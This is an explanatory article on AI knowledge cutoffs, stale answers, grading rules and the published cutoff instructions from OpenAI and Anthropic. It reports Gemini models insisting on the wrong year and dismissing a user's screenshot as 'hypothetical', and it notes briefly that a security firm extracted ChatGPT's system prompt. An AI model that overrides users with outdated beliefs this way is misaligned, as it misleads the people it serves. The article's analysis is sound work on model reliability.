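# Knowledge cutoffs and time-sensitive facts in accuracy rules for AI assistants

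## What is a knowledge cutoff, and how does a true answer become a false one?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large collection of text. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which that collection contains little or nothing. Because the model stays the same while the world changes, a user who asks who holds an office, what something costs or what the law requires may get an answer that was true at the cutoff but has since become false. Companies write rules for such answers, and the people who grade the answers need rules too.

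### How an assistant is made and graded

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over web pages, books and other text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the model answers many questions, each answer receives a grade, and the developer adjusts the parameters again to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. Anthropic (2026) describes the same two stages for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

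A rater is a person who gives such grades by applying a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Often another model, called an AI grader, does this job instead. Either may work from a reference answer, with instructions to treat it as correct.

Developers and researchers use the same arrangement to test finished models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about dated news events to several dozen models. An AI grader compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0 for no overlap, 1 for some of the core ideas and 2 for all of them. Two people then scored 500 of the questions by hand. Their agreement with the AI grader was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but it only concerns whether an answer matches the reference, so the people and the AI can agree on a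 wrong grade if the reference is wrong.

After release, a model's parameters do not change until the developer trains it again, and ordinary conversations do not alter them. Browsing, the use of a web search tool, adds current text to the model's input alongside the user's question. Without browsing, information about later events reaches the model only if someone types it in. Careful reasoning cannot replace that information, since nothing in the training text implies, for example, the name of a minister whom a government will appoint next spring.

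### Four dates and one minister

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines the staleness of a fact by two times, the cutoff and the moment of the query. Grading brings in two more:

- the **cutoff**, when the model's text runs out;
- the **question date**, when the user asks;
- the **grading date**, when a rater or AI grader scores the answer;
- the **reference date**, when somebody wrote the reference answer.

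Suppose a model has a cutoff of 31 January 2026. Alder has been a country's transport minister since 2024, and on 10 April 2026 the prime minister replaces Alder with Birch. An assistant that uses this model and can't browse the web always answers "Alder" when users ask who the transport minister is.

A user who asks on 1 March gets a true answer. If a rater checks that answer against the news on 1 June, the rater finds Birch and marks the answer wrong. The rater is mistaken, because the answer was true when the user read it.

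A user who asks on 1 May gets a stale answer, meaning one that was true at the cutoff but is false on the question date. The grade depends on the date of the reference answer. If the reference answer is from February, it names Alder, so the stale answer passes and an assistant with browsing that correctly answers "Birch" fails. If it is from late April, the stale answer fails and "Birch" passes.

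Suppose a different model with the same cutoff answers "Cole", the minister whom Alder succeeded in 2024. A rater who knows only that Birch is in office cannot distinguish this mistake from "Alder", but the two have different causes. The second model's training text covered about two years of Alder in the job, so with better recall it would have answered "Alder". Neither model could have recalled "Birch", who took office after the cutoff. A rater can separate the cases by checking whether the answer was true at the cutoff. If it was already false, the model could have avoided the error. If it became false later, the model could not have known the new fact, though it might still have known that ministers change and that its information had an end date.

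Safety limits can go stale as well as names. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not include a warning that the information might be out of date. It also omitted that the European Union had made 15 its biological limit in February 2024, some months after the knowledge cutoff their test estimated for the model. The question contained no word like "current" or "latest" to mark it as time-sensitive.

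### Why the cutoff is not a single day

The minister example relies on a sharp cutoff at 31 January. If Birch had taken over on 20 January, the model's training text would contain perhaps a few days of reports naming Birch and two years of reports naming Alder. The answer "Alder" would then be false even at the cutoff, and the model could in principle have avoided the error, but few people would expect it to. The last months before any cutoff also tend to be thinly covered, because people keep writing about events for years afterward, in retrospectives, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions.

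Some providers acknowledge this by stating two dates. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and a separate training data cutoff. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable date of February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. An event in May 2025 falls between the two dates, so the model may or may not have learned about it. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable date of May 2026, but Anthropic (2026), in a summary of its training data, gives a web collection period that runs to July.

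By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models. So even a new model's knowledge is some months old. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* estimates that in fast-moving fields, half of what a model learned stops being valid within six months of the cutoff.

### Old copies in new data

Besides having thin recent coverage, a collection of text gathered in 2023 can consist largely of pages written years before. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how this affects models, in *Dated Data*. Their motivating example was a person asking for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code effectively stops in 2022. They introduced the term "effective cutoff" and defined it separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version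 that a model matches most closely. The term is now also used more loosely for the date up to which a model's knowledge of a subject is good.

The method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of values, and averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They ran a similar test on 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

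Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, fitted the March 2020 version of Wikipedia best, as expected. RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model fitted the mid-2019 version best. The researchers searched that data and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

They traced this to two causes. The first is Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers use. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia articles, in versions going back to 2016. The second is that deduplication, the step that should remove repeated text, is incomplete. Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in one dataset because their footnote numbers differed. In RedPajama's data, a single version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten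 times. An old page that appears ten times influences a model's training more than a new one that appears once, and nothing marks the new one as the replacement.

A comparison between two versions of the Pythia models makes the causal explanation fairly convincing. The Pile's makers deliberately included their 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. One version of Pythia was trained on the Pile as it was, and the other was trained on the same data after deduplication removed the extra copies. The second version lost the sharp minimum at March 2020 and matched an earlier Wikipedia.

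Perplexity is limited as evidence of what a model will answer. A model can fit the wording of a 2019 article best and still correctly name the minister of 2022, because it learned the name elsewhere. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) later used the perplexity method to predict the end of the training data for 13 models and found it off by 2.71 years on average. That is a poor result, but the method was not built for this task. RedPajama accounts for four years of error in that comparison, the same four years that *Dated Data* reported as a finding.

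### What later measurements found

Pęzik and colleagues tested models' answers directly. They drew questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven questions for each week, that nobody could have answered before the event. They then used a statistical procedure to find when each model's scores drop. The table compares those dates with the cutoff each provider states and the cutoff each model gives when asked.

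| Model | Provider's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates at which scores drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

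The third column is the least reliable. GPT-OSS-120B's estimate of its own cutoff was about two years too early, so a warning that relies on a model's estimate may give the wrong date.

The decline can be gradual, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4. Its average score was 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. (A July 2025 version of Anthropic's support page gives another date for this model, with training data up to March 2025.) The researchers suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial round of training, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight, so a shared cause, in the questions or in the public web data, would better explain the timing. The researchers also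 instructed models to write "I don't know" when they did not know, and Sonnet 4 declined 47 percent of the questions in its middle period, so part of its decline may be caution about things it had learned.

The final drops are firmer evidence. They differ from model to model, and several lie within a month or two of the stated cutoff.

### The model does not know what day it is

An assistant needs to know both its cutoff and today's date to judge whether its knowledge is old, but training doesn't provide today's date. In *Time craziness from the past*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling Gemini 2.5 the date in March 2025. The model maintained that it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, reports that the consumer version of the same model gave the right date while the version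 in Google's developer studio did not. One reply attributed the difference to the search and other tools in the consumer product.

Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar exchange with Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before the model's release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. It accused Karpathy of trickery until it got access to live information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

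The usual remedy is to put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. ChatGPT's July 2024 system prompt, which the security company SplxAI got the product to print out, listed the knowledge cutoff (January 2022) directly above the current date. Developers add similar lines to the prompts in their own products. One developer, in the OpenAI forum thread *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, used "Today's date is Thu, 8 Jan 2026".

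Van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked it for the year, and they gave it fragments such as "In 2019 there" and recorded whether the likeliest next word was past tense ("was") or present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the tense switches is the model's implicit present. Without a date in the prompt, both measures landed within about a year of the end of the training data. The researchers then trained a small model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, to expect the year in its system prompt, and tried 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the target year correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses switched at that year in only 1.7 percent of cases. Among the larger models, the best result for tense was 53.3 percent, from Qwen3.5-27B, which stated the year correctly every time.

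Most of those target years are decades or centuries away from the training data, whereas a real product has to shift the model by a year or two. The largest model in the study is also small compared with a commercial assistant. The result is still a reason to check behaviour separately, because an assistant that can state today's date may go on writing as if its cutoff were the present.

Supplying the date also causes a problem for people who test models. Willison (2025) found in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that OpenAI was sending the date to GPT-5 even when a developer used the API and wrote a separate system prompt. In February 2026, a developer complained about this in the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer's tests had to stay fixed in time because they contained search results from a particular day. Three of four models followed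 an instruction to behave as though it were 6 February, but GPT-5 mini used 12 February, the date in the hidden prompt. The developer asked for a way to disable or override the injected date. Without one, the date in the prompt advances every day while a stored test question about "the current minister" keeps its old reference answer.

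## What do published rules tell assistants to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that apply when a model's knowledge may be out of date. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, has general rules on uncertainty and accuracy. Anthropic's rules are in the system prompt of its Claude apps and deal specifically with the knowledge cutoff. Raters would grade some answers differently depending on which text they used.

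### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) lists outdated information as one type of uncertainty. Under the spec, assistants should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. A separate clause requires factual claims to be correct.

"Would" and "should" cover different users. Someone who needs the transport minister's name for a formal letter would probably check it after a warning that it might be old. Someone settling an argument about who was in the cabinet in 2025 doesn't need the warning. "Should" adds users who might ignore a warning but have good reason not to, such as a factory manager who asks about blood lead levels and would otherwise apply an outdated limit. The assistant, and later the rater, must infer the user's purpose, often from a single line of text.

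The demand for correct claims is harder to apply to a stale answer, because it doesn't specify the date on which a claim must be correct. In the minister example, "Alder" was correct at the cutoff but incorrect on 1 May, when the user read it. OpenAI's stated purpose supports using the date of reading. Its overview of risks lists factual mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose, among "execution errors". To reduce their impact, OpenAI wants models to avoid errors, express uncertainty and give users what they need for an informed decision. Users make that decision after they ask, so a fact that was true only at the cutoff is little help to them. A model with no information about Birch can still express uncertainty about Alder. How much credit it gets for doing so depends on the Spec's ranking of outcomes, from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one.

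The rules also have different levels of authority. OpenAI's five levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and much of the Spec consists of defaults that developers or users can override. If a developer's program fills a form field with the minister's name and accepts nothing else, a warning would break it, so an assistant that answers only "Alder" is doing what the developer wants. A rater who sees only the question and the answer would mark the warning as missing. Even the developer may not know all the instructions, since OpenAI can insert system messages that developers don't see, like the hidden date in GPT-5's prompt.

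OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes list no change to the clause on outdated information, though they include unspecified small edits. A knowledge cutoff is a limit, so the new section may matter more for stale answers than the older clause.

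The change on premises matters because a model can treat recent news as an error. For example, a user might ask in May why Birch, who replaced Alder as minister after the model's January cutoff, cancelled a railway line. The model's training data names only Alder as minister, so the question seems to have a false premise. An assistant that "corrects" the user replaces a true statement with an outdated one.

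### Anthropic's cutoff paragraph

Anthropic's archive of system prompts goes back to July 2024, according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The 2026 prompts have a paragraph on the knowledge cutoff near the end. A recent example, dated 9 November, is in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English. It puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026. Claude should then:

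- answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from today's date;
- admit that it often can't know about events that may be later than the cutoff;
- for current news and events, such as who holds an office, give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point to web search;
- admit when it is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, and suggest turning on web search;
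- neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't verify;
- mention the cutoff only when relevant;
- point out wherever its knowledge could be superseded, and direct the user to web search.

The instruction on officeholders is precise enough to grade answers against. Suppose a user asks who the transport minister is and web search is off. "Alder" alone breaks the rule because it doesn't tell the user that the answer may be out of date or when it was last known to be true. "I can't know who the minister is" also breaks it, because Claude must give its latest information. "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed, and a web search would confirm it" complies. A version without "in January" would also comply, because Anthropic lets the model judge whether the cutoff is relevant.

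A rater can assign these grades without looking up who the minister is, and the grades are the same on 1 March, when Alder is still in office, as on 1 May, when Birch is. The Model Spec requires claims to be correct, so if the rater judges by the date of the question, the bare answer "Alder" passes on 1 March and fails on 1 May. Anthropic's rule is therefore easier to apply consistently, but a rater who uses it alone will give a flagged answer the same grade whether or not it misleads the user.

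To match a highly informed person, the model has to reason from the date in its prompt as well as recall old facts. Such a person, on learning that it is December, would work out that scheduled elections had taken place and that any price they remembered was more than six months old. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models can state the date in their prompt far more reliably than they can adjust their verb tenses to it.

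The same comparison sets a strict standard for the last weeks before the cutoff, which training text covers thinly. Read literally, Anthropic's instruction counts it as a mistake if the assistant doesn't know about a minister appointed on 20 May. But nothing in the paragraph prevents a rater from excusing the gap.

Two of the instructions are in tension. Claude should mention the cutoff only when relevant, but should point out "wherever" its knowledge could be superseded. New events or findings could supersede the population of a city, the recommended treatment for an illness or the number of known moons of Saturn. Taken literally, the second instruction would require a warning about outdated information in a large share of factual answers. Elsewhere in the same prompt, Anthropic wants caveats to be brief, with most of the response on the main answer, but this limits only the length of these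 warnings and not their frequency.

The instruction about certainty in Anthropic's prompt for Claude mixes up weak recall and outdated knowledge. If Claude is unsure when a medieval battle took place, its memory is weak, but the fact is not out of date. Anthropic still tells Claude to suggest a search for "newer information". A search would help, but that explanation for it would mislead the user. A rater has to distinguish failures of recall from outdated answers, even though the prompt prescribes much the same response to both.

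### How the wording changed during 2026

The prompts for February to April are in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, and the June prompt is in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page that also gives the text in English. The table shows how old each model's knowledge was on the date of its prompt.

| Prompt date (2026) | Model | Reliable cutoff | Age of knowledge | Cutoff paragraph |
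|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | 8 months | Long version |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Beginning of August 2025 | 6½ months | Long version |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 2½ months | Long version |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | End of January 2026 | 4 months | Short version |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 2 months | Short version |
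| 9 November | Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 5 months | Short version |

The long version has about 250 words and is the same for all three models except for the dates. By 9 June, Anthropic had cut it to about 140 words without removing any of the instructions. Anthropic still used that wording for Opus 5 in November.

Some details changed. In the long version, Claude had to speak up unless it was "absolutely certain" of something. The short version lowers that standard slightly, to "certain". "Elected officials" became "officeholders", which also covers judges and central bankers. The long version included knowledge that later events could make "incomplete", while the short one mentions only knowledge that could be superseded. For example, a list of a director's films becomes incomplete when a new film comes out, although everything on the list is still true.

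These details probably come from a general edit for length, since Anthropic shortened many other passages of the prompt in the same way, including those on malicious code and political topics. A rater who graded answers by the difference between "certain" and "absolutely certain" would be relying on a distinction Anthropic may not have intended.

The instructions also don't vary with the age of the model's knowledge. Opus 4.6 was missing eight months of news when its prompt came out and Opus 5 was missing two, but both had to flag an officeholder in the same way. The model can adjust only by using the current date, which the app puts into a placeholder in the prompt at the start of each conversation. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) points out that this placeholder appears just once in Claude Fable 5.1's prompt, near the end. That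 position lets Anthropic cache the long unchanging text before it instead of processing that text again for each conversation.

Meanwhile, both companies were trying to reduce caveats. In March, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to Opus 4.7's prompt to disclose caveats briefly. A warning that information may be out of date is also a caveat, and neither text explains how to tell necessary caveats from unnecessary ones. A rater told to penalise needless caveats, but given no instructions about stale facts, could easily penalise the warning that Anthropic's cutoff paragraph requires.

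### Facts that Anthropic adds by hand

Anthropic also writes individual facts into its prompts. In February 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president of the United States, had defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and had taken office on 20 January 2025. It told Claude to mention this only when relevant.

The general rule should have been enough here. Opus 4.6 had a reliable cutoff at the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, and Anthropic lists its training data as running to August 2025. The latest information in that data was that Trump was president. Willison explains that without the added line the model would deny that he was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. This is plausible, since the training text would have had years of articles rejecting Trump's claim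 to a second term and only a few months of articles describing him as president again.

The prompt for Opus 4.7 omits the line, which Willison attributes to the model's later cutoff of January 2026. But Anthropic had already left it out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the training data for both 4.6 models ends in August 2025, although their reliable cutoffs are about two months apart. The end date of the data therefore can't explain why only one of their prompts has the line. Sonnet 4.6 may have learned more from the later months, or Anthropic may have decided that the line was no longer worth including.

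A notice about export controls covers events after the end of May, which Opus 5 could not have learned about in training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Under the general rule, Claude would neither confirm nor deny a user's account of the suspension. That is reasonable for most news, but it would look evasive or ignorant when the news is about Anthropic's own products.

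In the notice, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers on the subject. Anthropic adds that Claude knows of the events only from this text and that things may have changed since. Claude should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

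The notice will stay accurate longer than the line about the president because it consists of dated claims, which tie a fact to a stated time. Later events can't change the fact that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. But "Donald Trump is the current president" would become false on the day a successor took office, and every conversation would contain the error until somebody at Anthropic edited the prompt.

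Anthropic's prompts contain a small example of time-sensitive wording. The July prompt for Opus 5 says that some questions put to Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead, and that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" The same words were still there on 9 November, more than three months later.

Anthropic also tells Claude that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline has permanently closed, and instructs it to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead. This instruction was already in the February prompt for Opus 4.6, so the helpline closed well before Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026, but Opus 5's prompt still includes it. Many web pages probably still list the old number, and as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia, old pages can outnumber current ones in a model's training data.

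A general rule to give the latest information from before the cutoff does not help when the model fails to recall it, as with the president and perhaps the helpline. A rule to admit ignorance of later events leads to a poor answer when the company could easily have supplied the fact, as with the export controls. Adding the fact by hand works in both cases, but somebody has to notice the problem first. This is only practical for facts that many users ask about or that could do serious harm if wrong, so Anthropic is unlikely to add a line about Alder and Birch.

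### What the model received and what a rater can see

The Model Spec and Anthropic's system prompts also affect a model in different ways. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training and evaluation. A rater who grades answers against the Spec during training helps produce the behaviour it describes.

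A system prompt gives the model instructions at run time, so Anthropic can change them without retraining the model. Anthropic published three versions of the prompt for Opus 5 between July and November 2026. A prompt can also include recent news that came out after the model was trained.

But a system prompt only affects conversations that include it. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own products. Developers who want Claude to follow the cutoff paragraph there have to write a similar one themselves. If an answer from such a product doesn't warn that its information may be out of date, Claude has not disobeyed Anthropic's prompt, because it never received it. The answer shows only the habits Claude learned in training. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer came from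 the app or the API can't tell whether they are grading those habits or Claude's compliance with the prompt.

Even the app's prompt is only partly public. Willison notes that the published text omits the descriptions of tools such as web search. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, the model answered that the app adds more instructions depending on which features are on, including guidelines for web search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the evidence, since Fable 5.1 had just described detailed rules for ending a conversation that appear nowhere in the published text.

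This gap matters for stale answers because most of the cutoff paragraph assumes that search is off. For example, it has Claude suggest that the user turn search on. The published prompts contain a few instructions for when search is on, such as the one in the export-control notice and, since October, a rule against giving doses of children's medicines from memory, but these don't settle the ordinary case. If Claude could have searched but answered "Alder, though this may have changed", a rater has to guess whether the unpublished guidelines required a search.

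A rater may not know which model wrote the answer. Users can switch models during a conversation, and Anthropic warns Claude that earlier messages reporting a different knowledge cutoff may still be accurate. The app can also switch models automatically, since Opus 5 may answer when a question to Fable 5.1 triggers its safeguards. Fable 5.1's reliable cutoff is a month later than Opus 5's, so the same error about an event in mid-June could be avoidable for Fable 5.1 but not for Opus 5.

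## Which answers need a warning that they may be out of date?

Anthropic's instruction that Claude point out wherever its knowledge could be out of date is too broad to apply literally. A workable rule has to base the warning on how likely the fact is to have changed since the cutoff and how much harm the old version would do.

### The chance that a fact has changed

Suppose a fact changes r times a year on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. Divide the t years since the cutoff into n short intervals. Each interval has a chance of about rt/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one change is therefore

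1 − e^(−rt)

The table gives the result for three facts when the model's knowledge is 18 months old (t = 1.5).

| Fact | Changes per year (r) | rt | Chance that it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office that changes hands every four years | 0.25 | 0.375 | about 31% |
| A price that changes twice a year | 2 | 3 | about 95% |
| A country's capital city | 0.001 | 0.0015 | about 0.15% |

A rater can estimate r by dividing the number of past changes by the number of years. If a ministry has changed hands five times in 20 years, r is 0.25. The value for capitals means that each country moves its capital once every thousand years, or that one country somewhere in the world does so about every five years.

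The time t runs from the effective cutoff for the subject to the date of the question. For an office with r = 0.25, the chance of a change was about 15 percent when Claude Opus 4.6's prompt came out, eight months after the model's cutoff, and about 4 percent when Opus 5's came out, two months after its cutoff.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained models to make this kind of estimate. They used 322 time-dependent questions that people had typed into a search engine. Between 2018 and 2021, 48 percent of the answers changed, which in the formula corresponds to one change every four and a half years. Their better system assigned a probability to each of 13 possible durations for a fact, rather than assuming a constant rate of change. It then lowered a question-answering model's confidence according to the chance that the fact had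 expired. This reduced one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131.

### Where the formula fails

The formula's assumption that a change is equally likely at any moment doesn't hold for offices with elections on fixed dates. Suppose a model's cutoff is June 2028 and a user asks in December 2029 who the US president is. The formula gives a 31 percent chance that the answer has changed. The real chance is close to 100 percent, because Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029 and the constitution doesn't allow a third. If both dates were two years earlier, no presidential election would fall between them, so only a death, resignation or removal could make the answer out of date. For any office with a fixed term, a rater should check when the term ends before using the formula.

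How often a fact changes can also vary over time. Zhang and Choi give the example of the world's tallest building, which is surpassed more often as technology advances.

The formula also treats each fact separately, but one decision can change thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. An estimate of r based on a single ward's history would have been near zero, yet every postal address in the country lost its district that day. The provincial merger was foreseeable, since the National Assembly had adopted it on 12 June.

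*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on this reform, and its results undermine another assumption, that the model's answer was right at the cutoff. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform. But when asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11 percent of the time. When the question included a date after the reform, the figure rose, in some cases to 100 percent. These models had learned the new fact and still gave the old one, so an estimate that counts from the cutoff would miss the problem.

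### When a warning is worth its cost

A high chance of change doesn't always justify a warning. A warning is worth giving when

chance of change × loss from relying on the old fact > cost of the warning to the reader.

Suppose a warning takes five seconds to read. A user is writing a formal letter to an officeholder, and sending it to the wrong person would waste half an hour. With a 31 percent chance that the officeholder has changed, the expected loss is about nine minutes, so the warning is clearly worthwhile. If the letter depends on the name of a capital city instead, the expected loss is under three seconds and the warning isn't worth reading. It also isn't worth reading if the user needs the officeholder's name for a casual quiz, where a mistake wastes perhaps ten seconds and the expected loss is about three seconds.

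A warning is worthwhile when the chance that the fact has changed exceeds the burden of the warning divided by the loss from a stale answer. For the letter, this threshold is about 0.3 percent. If a mistake could put someone in hospital, the threshold is so low that almost any realistic chance of change justifies a warning. Zhang and Choi's system consulted a newer copy of Wikipedia when a fact was at least 50 percent likely to have changed. By this reasoning, that threshold suits a case where a stale answer is only twice as bad as having to do a lookup.

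The numbers are invented, and an assistant rarely knows the real ones. The Model Spec's "would or should" criterion is a version of the same test that doesn't require calculation.

The loss from an outdated answer should include only what a warning could prevent, since a reader who was going to check anyway gains nothing from it. The downside of a warning is probably more than the few seconds it takes to read, because readers who see the same one on every answer will learn to skip it, even when it matters.

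### RecencyQA

An assistant that follows this test has to estimate r from the question. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, built a dataset called RecencyQA to measure how well models do that. It sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes:

- within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks or a month;
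- within a few months, a year or a few years;
- after many years;
- never.

Each question also has a label for whether that rate is steady. The researchers call a question stationary if it always belongs in the same class, such as a question about when an annual conference takes place. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, because its answer can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them. The dataset has 2,910 stationary and 1,121 non-stationary questions.

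Some of the questions came from three existing datasets, including FreshQA, a set of 600 questions about current and changing facts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the others. Llama then classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. With 12 classes, 13 samples guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, not a strict majority as the researchers say.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted on whether each question was stationary, and the researchers compared the result with Llama's 13 answers. If Llama had given more than one class, the researchers labelled the question non-stationary regardless of the vote. If Llama had always given the same class but the vote was for non-stationary, they dropped the question.

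People checked only a sample of 240 questions. Six graduate students labelled them, three to each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. This matched the dataset's class for 76 percent of questions, or 81 percent when a neighbouring class also counted as a match. For the stationarity label, the match was 78 percent. The students also saw a short context that Llama had written to fit the intended class, so agreement might be lower without it.

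The researchers then tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all much less capable than today's commercial assistants. Google's Gemma 3 27B was best at choosing the right class. After seeing a few examples, it did so 52 percent of the time and came within one class 79 percent of the time. When Qwen 2.5 72B reasoned step by step, it came within one class 81 percent of the time but chose the right class only 43 percent of the time.

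Those scores are more useful for deciding on a warning than they seem. If a model's knowledge is six months old, anything that changes monthly or faster has almost certainly changed, so confusing the seven fastest classes with one another doesn't affect the decision. Mistakes among the slower classes matter more. After 18 months, a fact that changes yearly has a 78 percent chance of being out of date, compared with 31 percent for one that changes every four years. Both are far above the threshold for the formal letter.

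Without any context, Gemma scored 56 percent on stationary questions and 42 percent on non-stationary ones. Part of the gap may come from the labelling, since a question that confused Llama would get scattered answers and so count as non-stationary. But non-stationary questions are also harder to classify. The wording of the medal-table question, for example, doesn't show whether the Games are on, so a model needs the date and some knowledge of current events to choose a class. Adding the context raised Gemma's score on non-stationary questions to 49 percent.

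Another test gave Gemma the same question with two contexts that called for different classes. Gemma was right 47 percent of the time with the first context and 45 percent with the second, but right with both for only 15 percent of questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been about 21 percent. Gemma often seems to give the same estimate of how fast an answer changes even when the circumstances differ.

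### Evergreen questions

A simpler approach, from Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, sorts questions into evergreen ones, whose answers stay the same, and mutable ones, whose answers change. They collected 4,757 questions, mostly real queries to a Russian-language chat assistant, plus 1,449 that GPT-4.1 generated. Trained linguists wrote or checked the labels, and GPT-4.1 translated the questions so the set covers seven languages.

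As a rule of thumb, the linguists treated a fact as established if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. A fact that changes once in 25 years has about a 6 percent chance of changing within 18 months. That chance is low enough to ignore for trivia but not for the dose of a medicine, so an answer may need a warning even if the fact is labeled evergreen.

The researchers trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,270. They measured weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1. EG-E5 averaged 0.906 across the languages. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and a random baseline scored 0.637. A small dedicated classifier can do this sorting at least as well as the much larger models of early 2025.

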